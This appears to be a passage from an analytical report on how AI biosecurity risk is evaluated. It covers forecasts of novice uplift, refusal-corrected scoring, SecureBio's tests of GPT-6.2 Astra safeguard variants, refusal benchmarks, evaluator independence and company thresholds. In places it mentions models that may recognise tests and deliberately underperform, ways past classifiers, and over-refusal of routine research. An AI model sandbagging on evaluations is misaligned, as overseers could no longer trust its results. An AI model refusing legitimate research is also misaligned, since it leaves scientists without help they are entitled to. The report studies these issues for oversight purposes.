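It may seem odd that five times as much success would only double the risk. The simplest explanation is that much of the risk has nothing to do with novices. Suppose that accidents, governments and skilled attackers account for 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3%, and novices for the other 0.1. If the novices' part grows in proportion to their success rate, then:

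- fivefold success gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%
- tenfold success gives 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2%

These figures are close to the survey's medians of 0.7% and 1.3%. Respondents may not have reasoned this way, and the medians are rounded, but the two judgements are at least consistent.

### Why the doubling is an opinion

A trial could measure the fivefold uplift, but respondents had to judge for themselves how many people would try to cause an outbreak, how many the authorities would catch, and how far a disease would spread. Their answers may also reflect more than the novices' new skills. Someone who hears that a 2026 trial found fivefold uplift also learns that AI has improved quickly, and might reasonably infer that it now helps specialists more too. Part of the higher estimate would then come from that inference, and preventing the uplift among novices would not remove all of the added risk.

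Events are unlikely to show who is right. The chance that 2028 passes without such an outbreak is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 99.3% if it is 0.7%, so a year without one would hardly favour either estimate. At those rates, it would take about 750 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. By contrast, the forecasts of the trial were checked against real data within months, and most were wrong.

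Respondents agreed more closely about the risk in the second survey. By then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and people can move towards the middle of a group without becoming more accurate.

Righetti's model of the same link has the advantage of splitting it into separate quantities, so a critic can dispute one and recalculate. It gives a steeper rise in risk, partly because it covers only lone attackers and very small groups, leaving out the accidents and state programmes that novices' skills would not affect. But its inputs also rest heavily on judgement, and the two estimates are not fully independent, since Righetti thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run a survey for it.

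### An earlier survey with the opposite error

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the institute's earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, a written test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The later panel erred in the other direction, overestimating how much AI would help with laboratory work.

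By the first panel's reasoning, the risk should have risen to around 1.5% once o3 reached that level. The second panel answered after o3 had reached it, but again gave a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The two panels were not the same, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. A milestone may also seem more alarming in a hypothetical question than after a model has passed it. If so, people who now say that fivefold uplift would double the risk might raise their estimates by less if a trial actually found it.

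The median forecast in the later survey was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give more accurate advice. A repeat trial of the same size could reveal a large underestimate, but it could not distinguish the 2026 forecast from no change, because 7% would mean five or six successes instead of the original four.

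## How testing conditions and disclosure affect a published result

Evaluators test a particular version of a model, with certain tools and settings, and with some safeguards on and others off. Two evaluators can therefore publish quite different results for a model of the same name, even if neither made a mistake.

### Why one model can have several scores

Many of the differences come from elicitation. For example, users can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and SecureBio ran its question-and-answer tests of GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. Using the developer's advice makes sense because it knows the model best, but it means the evaluator relies partly on a company that might prefer a low score.

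The published score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model completes a task 20% of the time. An evaluator who runs it ten times and averages the results will report about 20%. If the evaluator instead counts the task as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The average is the better guide for a user who has only one chance or can't tell a good result from a bad one, while the higher figure is better for someone who can easily check each result and keep the one that works.

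An agent's score also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology in agent tasks but sometimes submitted code with trivial formatting errors. Software that returned the error message and allowed another attempt would probably have raised the model's score without changing its knowledge of biology.

Evaluators who test a model before its release have to use early versions, and the developer can keep training the model or adjusting its safeguards after they finish. SecureBio, for example, had access to two test versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026 and ran its question-and-answer tests on the newer one. Results from such tests apply to the released model only if any later changes were small.

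### How refusals change a score

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refuses the other 20. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score is 60%. If the evaluator leaves them out, its score is 60/80, or 75%. Evaluators call the second figure a refusal-corrected score.

The 60% measures how much correct help a user would get from this version of the model. The 75% estimates what the model could do if someone removed or bypassed its safeguards, assuming it would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. That assumption is doubtful because models tend to refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Without refusals, the model's score could be anywhere from 60%, if it got all 20 refused questions wrong, to 80%, if it got them all right.

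The more questions a model refuses, the wider the range of scores it could have gotten without refusals. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the HPCT after correction for refusals, but Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions. If a model answers only 10 of 100 questions and gets seven right, its refusal-corrected score is 70%, but its score without refusals could be anything from 7% to 97%.

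How refusals are scored can also reverse a ranking. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 had a refusal-corrected score of 57.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5's 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If refusals counted as zero, GPT-5.4 would score about 48% (0.84 × 57.2%) and GPT-5.5 would score at least 50%.

Refusals can be hard to identify, so a high refusal rate can exaggerate how much help a model withheld. In several agent tasks, GPT-5.5 said it would not help and then gave a partly correct answer. SecureBio's refusal-corrected figures for one group of tasks exclude all such attempts, even those that earned points. On one task, the model said it was refusing in every attempt, so SecureBio could not calculate a refusal-corrected score, although many attempts met a good number of the marking criteria.

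### What different versions of GPT-6.2 Astra revealed

The best way to avoid guessing how a model would have answered the questions it refused is to test a version that doesn't refuse. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some had the full safeguards the public would get, others had trained refusals but no biological classifiers, and the railfree version had neither. SecureBio compared them on a high-risk biology task.

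| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | No | No | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | Yes | No | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Yes | No | 100% |
| Full protection (three versions) | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI test models had refused every request on this task even with their classifiers off, so 2.1% was a striking change. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and reported the problem in its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Updated versions arrived on November 6, leaving SecureBio a week to test them before it delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

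An evaluator with access only to the fully protected versions would have missed the gap, because the classifiers blocked every request whether or not the model itself would have refused. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important as a second layer because attackers might get past the classifiers or a developer might switch them off for trusted users.

A test of ability alone would also have missed the gap. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the task, close to the 72.8% for the railfree version of GPT-6 Astra, but the refusal rate without classifiers had fallen from 100% to about 2%. On the VCT, the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio compared had different safeguards but similar refusal-corrected scores, about 59% to 62%. SecureBio points out that these scores don't describe the help available to users of the protected model.

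The 100% refusal rate after the fix is good evidence about this task but weaker evidence about others, because OpenAI knew where the problem had appeared and could have corrected the model's behaviour only on similar requests. The size of the test also matters, because a model that refused all of 100 independent requests could still answer up to about 3% of such requests.

SecureBio takes some precautions against narrow fixes. According to its published principles, it gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't work on individual tasks, and forbids them to train on its tests. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models perform differently on them.

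### What refusal tests measure

*BioTIER* tests only whether a model responds to a prompt. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. Those 144 include harmless questions that touch on dangerous subjects, so a model can't do well by refusing every prompt that contains alarming words.

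SecureBio reports separate scores for prompts a model should refuse and prompts it should answer, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. If the two groups were combined, the same model would score 73%, and readers couldn't tell from that score that it had failed every prompt it should have answered.

The right response can also depend on who is asking. Of the 398 prompts, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, and *BioTIER* classifies the other 149 as research that verified scientists should be able to discuss with a model. Refusing those 149 may protect the public when the user is unverified, but it may obstruct the work of a verified virologist.

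Neither score measures ability. When a model refuses, we don't learn whether it knew the answer, and when it responds, we don't learn whether its advice would work. A model that knows little biology could get a terrible score by answering every dangerous prompt with nonsense, even though it poses little risk. A highly capable model could get a perfect score and still be dangerous if an attacker got past its safeguards.

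*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents. It tested ten models, in 16 combinations of model and agent software, on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard that only careful analysis reveals. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

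The two refusal rates were strongly correlated (0.91), which suggests that most safeguards reacted to the wording of a request rather than to its danger. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since some routine tasks could have harmful uses and developers may reasonably choose to be strict. But it is hard to defend a system that is stricter with published research than with a concealed hazard.

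An agent that carries out a hazardous task may have missed the hazard or recognised it and continued anyway. To investigate, Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether to accept each task. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks in this version, compared with 13% when told to do them. The improvement is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few real decisions remained to analyse. Recognising a hazard takes some knowledge of biology, but it is a different ability from helping someone create one.

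Models can be compared only if they are tested with the same safeguards active. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer of *BioTIER*'s dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4, but it drew no conclusion about the released model, because it had tested GPT-5.5 without classifiers and GPT-5.4 with them.

### Refusal rates after release

A company can change the safeguards on a model it hosts at any time, so a refusal rate published at release may soon be out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how results changed when SecureBio staff reran the same prompts.

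| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Permitted prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46%, later 74% | steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 99% throughout | 37.3%, later 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 88.5%, later about 80% | 97% to 99% throughout |

Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, Opus 5.5 began answering about 28 more of the 144 permitted prompts while still refusing nearly all the dangerous ones. This clear improvement fits Anthropic's statement that it had been reducing false alarms from its classifiers. Grok 4.7 became less strict. Its 8.5-point drop means that it responded to about 34 more of the 398 prompts that *BioTIER* says it should refuse.

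In all three cases, the main change was in how often the provider's system blocked requests, which suggests new filters or settings around the model. The models' underlying ability may have stayed the same. SecureBio now runs *BioTIER* regularly and publishes the results, which is the only way for outsiders to notice such changes unless the companies announce them.

Results can differ between users on the same day. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. An evaluator whose earlier tests led OpenAI to flag their account may therefore see more refusals than one with an ordinary account. Models may also recognise tests and deliberately underperform, so even a carefully documented result may not match their behaviour in ordinary use.

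### What developers should report

Readers can account for testing conditions only if evaluators disclose them. In biology, full disclosure would conflict with the need to keep dangerous questions secret. Wintermute and colleagues released only two example tasks and restricted access to the full set, so most outsiders can't check the rest.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this conflict. It sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer would leave the dangerous details out of its public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers would still have to take the details on trust, but they would no longer rely only on the developer,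 which has a commercial interest in the model.

Most of what STREAM asks for is not dangerous to publish.

| Subject | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which danger the test concerns, and what result would show or rule out the ability |
| Test and marking | The number and type of questions, an example, and how reliable the marking was |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to get its best performance |
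| Model's results | Averages or maximum scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty |
| Comparison | Who the human experts were and how they took the test, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | What would change the conclusion, how long staff had to study the results, and any notable disagreements |

The last row is unusual for a technical standard, but what it covers matters in practice. A company that studies its results for two days before a release has less chance to notice a mistake than one that takes a month. If the company reported disagreement among its staff, readers would also know that the published conclusion was a close call.

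STREAM covers how well a report documents a test, not how good the test is. A company could comply with every item by fully documenting a poor benchmark, and an excellent test described in one line would do badly. Compliance makes a test's weaknesses easier to find but doesn't mean there are none.

When McCaslin and colleagues introduced the standard in August 2025, they wrote that company reports often omitted basic details of their methods. Some gave only results with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be without them. Others left it unclear whether a low score was due to the model's limited capability, weak elicitation or refusals. Companies had also altered public benchmarks without adequately explaining how. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. The change probably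 improved the test, but readers can't compare the new scores with those on the original.

Reporting has since improved in places. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives the access dates and number of runs, states that the filters were off, and for some tests shows scores both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. Company reports still have gaps. For example, Anthropic has not published its threshold score for Mythos 5.2, and the two scientists' verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra has no human comparison. STREAM's criteria for benchmarks include both kinds of information, which would be just as useful in these cases.

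### Independence when the developer grants access

Outside evaluators can correct some of these problems, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Government institutes and academics also test models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) overstates the problem when it objects that claims about AI safety "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". However, only the developer can provide a guardrail-free version of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

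In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's main requirements. Evaluators need enough time, computing power and access to the model. They must at least be able to ask it open-ended questions, and ideally they also have access to its internal workings. They need control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

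SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it follows the standard in every assessment. It never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. OpenAI describes a somewhat broader check, in which it supports evaluators' publications after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Such a review can catch errors, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute a conclusion before publication.

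In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are too weak. The standard's checklist asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but does not specifically ask about jobs they recently left or hope to get. The journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. METR answered "No" to the checklist question for an assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed these talks itself, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would not have known.

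Better disclosure would not remove the pressure on evaluators who will need access again. Even without a threat, an evaluator may worry that the developer will choose someone else next time if it publishes a damaging report. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 covers the conditions of a single evaluation, while independence also depends on whether the evaluator can repeat the work and extend it to later models. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, none of which concerned biological weapons, groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access had partial independence at most.

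By that measure, SecureBio was only partly independent in its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. It chose its methods and published an unflattering finding, but it needed OpenAI's permission to begin, and other researchers can't repeat its work on the unreleased versions. The finding was also relatively easy for OpenAI to accept, because the company had fixed the problem by the time SecureBio published its summary on December 2. A serious problem still unsolved just before a release would strain the relationship more.

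The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to embed several outside organisations in their operations. These evaluators would keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and be free to say where they disagreed with one another or with its staff. Using several evaluators would make it harder for a company to rely on the most favourable one. But the company would still choose them unless the law required independent testing and gave that choice to someone else.

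Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone can download one, choose the tests and publish the results without asking the developer. Other researchers can then repeat the work on exactly the same model. But this independent testing can start only after the model is released, when the developer can no longer recall downloaded copies.

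## How AI companies turn results into safeguard decisions

The developer usually decides what to do about test results, even when someone else runs the tests. Most large developers have a written policy for this, built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

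### The thresholds in the companies' own words

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Google DeepMind has only one threshold.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons |
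| OpenAI | "High": the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "'novice' actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | "Critical": the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or do all the engineering or synthesis without people |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", which leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None published |

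The first row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework containing it "remains the foundation" of its approach. Google DeepMind's wording is from September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues still used it in their July 2026 comparison.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lower thresholds sound similar, but OpenAI's depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm. A model could therefore help novices enough to reach OpenAI's threshold without adding enough expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's.

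Anthropic defines its higher threshold more precisely in footnotes, which describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model reaches the threshold if it lets such a team do weapons work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

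The companies also differ in how they connect tests to thresholds. Anthropic's policy does not fix the tests in advance; the company says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about them. In practice, Anthropic relies heavily on graded plans and expert exercises. In the system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI lists one group of tests for its High threshold, another for its Critical threshold, and a third that is only informational. Google DeepMind relied mostly on benchmarks when Ho and Berg examined its evaluations in 2025.

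Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may still release a model that reaches the High capability threshold once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must meet this requirement during development as well, whether or not it plans a release.

### Claude Opus 4 and the risk Anthropic could not rule out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy was stricter in form than the current one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A model that reached the lower biological threshold needed a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

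Anthropic reported ten kinds of biological evaluation for Opus 4. The results were less clear than those for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, which had stayed below even the company's most conservative biological thresholds. Opus 4's uplift in the planning trial was just under the limit that Anthropic considered acceptable. The company could have counted this as a pass, although the trial had so few participants that the true figure could easily have been above the limit.

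Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Claude Opus 4 and switched on the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step. It did not say that the model had reached the threshold. The protections include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, and security measures against theft of the model. In its published plans, Anthropic (2026) also describes slower checks of finished conversations and a procedure for responding quickly when someone finds a way past the classifiers.

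### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding faults in laboratory protocols, open answers | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40% |
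| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the 63% of a strong individual expert, below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
| Experts' attempts to get help designing new threats | No conversation rated Critical |
| Seven specialists' own tasks, three to five hours each | Average success of about 7.7 on a ten-point scale |

SecureBio also gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison favours the agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Even a model of equal ability would probably score higher than o3 on them.

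The seven specialists thought the agent could considerably help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They also found errors that could set back someone with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. These findings don't show that a novice could cause severe harm with the agent's help. OpenAI rated the model High even though it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that a novice could do so.

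OpenAI's reason was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that small improvements add up. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with its predecessor. If every release helped novices 10% more than the last, no single increase would look alarming, but seven releases would nearly double the help (1.1⁷ = 1.95).

### Why a company might act without proof

Once a model came close to a threshold, both companies would leave off stronger safeguards only if they could show that the model fell short of it. Under a rule that required proof of danger, neither of the two models would have received those safeguards. Anthropic's current policy goes further and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their products and any theft of their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. That argument has to cover the safeguards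 as well as the model's ability.

The case for this reversal is a matter of expected costs. Safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the unprotected model would give attackers real help, *L* is the expected loss that safeguards would avert if it did, and *C* is what the safeguards cost.

As an invented example, suppose a helpful model would add a 1-in-1,000 chance of an outbreak costing $1 trillion, and safeguards would remove 80% of this added risk. Then *L* is 0.8 × 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $800 million. If the safeguards cost $30 million, including the value of the harmless work they block, they break even when *p* is 30/800, or 3.75%.

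- If *p* is 10%, the safeguards avert an expected $80 million and are worth their cost.
- If *p* is 3%, they avert $24 million and are not.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, it is probably harmless, but the safeguards are still worth using. A test that lowers the estimate from 10% to 5% should not change the decision, but one that lowers it to 3% should. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model that failed the test still had a 3% chance of being dangerous if elicitation was good and a 16% chance if it was poor, so only the well-run test would justify leaving the safeguards off.

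The argument is weakest in its estimate of *L*, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how far a disease would spread. Capability evaluations help estimate *p* but provide little evidence about *L*. If a helpful model added a risk of one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, *L* would be $8 million, and the $30 million safeguards would not be worth buying even if the model were certain to help attackers. The calculation therefore shows that a company can reasonably act without proof, but not that precaution is always right.

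The decision also depends on whose costs are counted. An outbreak would harm people all over the world, while the developer would pay for the safeguards and lose some customers. If the developer expected to bear only 1% of the loss, its own *L* would again be $8 million, and self-interest alone would lead it to leave the safeguards off.

### What the safeguards cost researchers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in those cases. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, so it could hide frequent interruptions for biologists. If 2% of sessions were about biology, the safeguards could trigger in every one of them and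 the overall rate could still be under 5%.

Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filters still stopped work with both peaceful and harmful uses, including virology and toxicology, so researchers in those fields, some of whom work on vaccines and treatments, still faced much of the disruption.

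False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose that ten of every million biology conversations come from would-be attackers, and that a filter stops nine of the ten and 2% of the others. It would interrupt about 20,000 harmless conversations to stop nine dangerous ones. If the developer could remove 85% of the blocks without letting more attackers through, about 3,000 harmless interruptions would remain. This would lower *C* in the formula above without changing *L*.

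We cannot tell from the size of the cut whether Anthropic managed this or accepted more risk in return for fewer complaints. We would also need to know how many dangerous requests the filters stopped before and after the change. SecureBio's repeated tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn measured refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests, and only refusals of harmless requests fell.

Companies can also give vetted scientists a less restricted model, so that safeguards hinder legitimate research less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model with two levels of safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, "trust-based access", for the company's life-science model.

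Vetting probably works better for large institutions than for independent scientists, who may have more trouble proving who they are and what they do. It also offers little protection against trusted insiders. For example, the Army researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed the vetting.

### What changed in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI has continued to treat its newer models as High in biological and chemical capability. It did so for GPT-5 in 2025, again without definitive evidence, and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November.

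Anthropic has become more definite about its lower threshold, which is whether a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed this threshold. By September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 did, so for this threshold the company no longer relies on being unable to rule the danger out.

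OpenAI similarly announced in 2026 that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. In both fields, acting early gave the company time to put safeguards in place before it had firmer evidence.

The harder judgements are now about the higher biological thresholds. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short, and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. One reason was the model's "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. This is relevant because the threshold is about replacing rare experts, and much of what they provide is judgement. But the team Anthropic imagines already includes people with recent doctorates, who might catch some of these mistakes.

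Mowshowitz accepts the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but is not convinced that Anthropic's method would show in advance that a model is about to cross the threshold. Each card reports a modest improvement, and each time the company decides that it is not enough to reach the threshold. OpenAI's argument about small steps applies here too. An evaluator could guard against gradual drift by stating, before testing the next model, what result would count as reaching the threshold.

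### Epoch AI's audit of eight companies

In June 2025, soon after the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight companies for the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. These shares are a poor measure of thoroughness because the total number of evaluations differed so much. Anthropic reported ten for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's and Meta's evaluations were less comprehensive than OpenAI's. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any biological evaluations.

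The companies often left out details that would have been safe to publish, such as the range of possible scores, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and who did the red-teaming. They also rarely ran one another's tests, so outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although the general capabilities of o4-mini and Opus 4 were about equal.

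Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding protections, because the same evaluations could not rule out the danger. These conclusions are consistent, because in the example above a *p* of 10% would be far from strong evidence of danger but still well over the break-even point.

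Ho and Berg expected that only physical trials could answer sceptics' main objections, and one large trial has since taken place. Outsiders now publish more, including unflattering findings such as those in the SecureBio report on GPT-6.2 Astra, and companies now have a reporting standard to follow.

Transparency about the decisions themselves has improved less, and readers now learn more about a model's scores than about which scores would have changed the decision. For Opus 4, Anthropic published the uplift multiples it used to judge the planning trial, though they were flawed. Its current policy has no such figures and names fewer tests in advance than earlier versions did. OpenAI's newest laboratory simulation has no threshold of concern yet, according to the system card quoted by Turner.

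### Companies as their own examiners

A developer sets its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides whether a model has passed, and it makes money from releasing the model. Ho and Berg point out that this gives companies a reason to test or report too little. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such decisions, also consists of the company's own leaders.

Anthropic's higher threshold illustrates the problem. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors develop weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In the card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this described help that "many models already" gave. It argued that a literal reading missed the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably change the wording. It did so a month later, "to better track the threat model of concern".

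To meet the new threshold, a model has to replace a rare specialist, which is much more than giving significant help, but the weapon only has to be about as harmful as COVID-19. The change may well be an improvement, since a threshold that many models already meet cannot guide decisions about the next one. But a company that changes a threshold after its models have arguably met it is asking for a lot of trust. Anthropic's openness about the problem helps, because outsiders can at least compare the two versions.

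Some evidence also suggests that companies do not always grade themselves leniently. Both decisions of 2025 went against the companies' immediate commercial interest. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. But this honesty required fairly little sacrifice, because companies can still release a model with a High rating or ASL-3 protections. A decision that delayed a profitable model for months would be stronger evidence.

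Anthropic's own commitments at the higher threshold are modest. It would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and share information about the most worrying threats with policymakers. It recommends that the whole industry make models secure enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse them. It says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone, because a developer that paused while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company does commit to keeping at least ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

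Outside review could make these judgements more credible. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and aims to have independent experts review them. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request such reviews and must approve the reviewers. This is a real check, although the reviewers only advise the company, which still makes the decisions.

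### Proposals for common thresholds

If each company sets its own thresholds, a cautious one may lose customers to a less cautious one. Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anterola and colleagues describe a cybersecurity case. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it High. Claude Mythos Preview completed six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold, although the company limited access to the model.

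Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, based on expected harm, that any company could exceed. For each route to an attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success. They subtract the same product for a world without AI to get the harm that AI adds. They then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model, counting ordinary public access as 1, vetted access as less than 1, and open weights as possibly more than 1.

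Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Expected deaths would rise by 200 a year, from 100 to 300. If limiting access to vetted users cut that increase to a tenth, the model would add 20 deaths a year, and if releasing its weights doubled the increase, it would add 400. Under a common limit of 50 added deaths a year, the developer could offer the model only to vetted users. None of the three companies' biological thresholds includes such a calculation.

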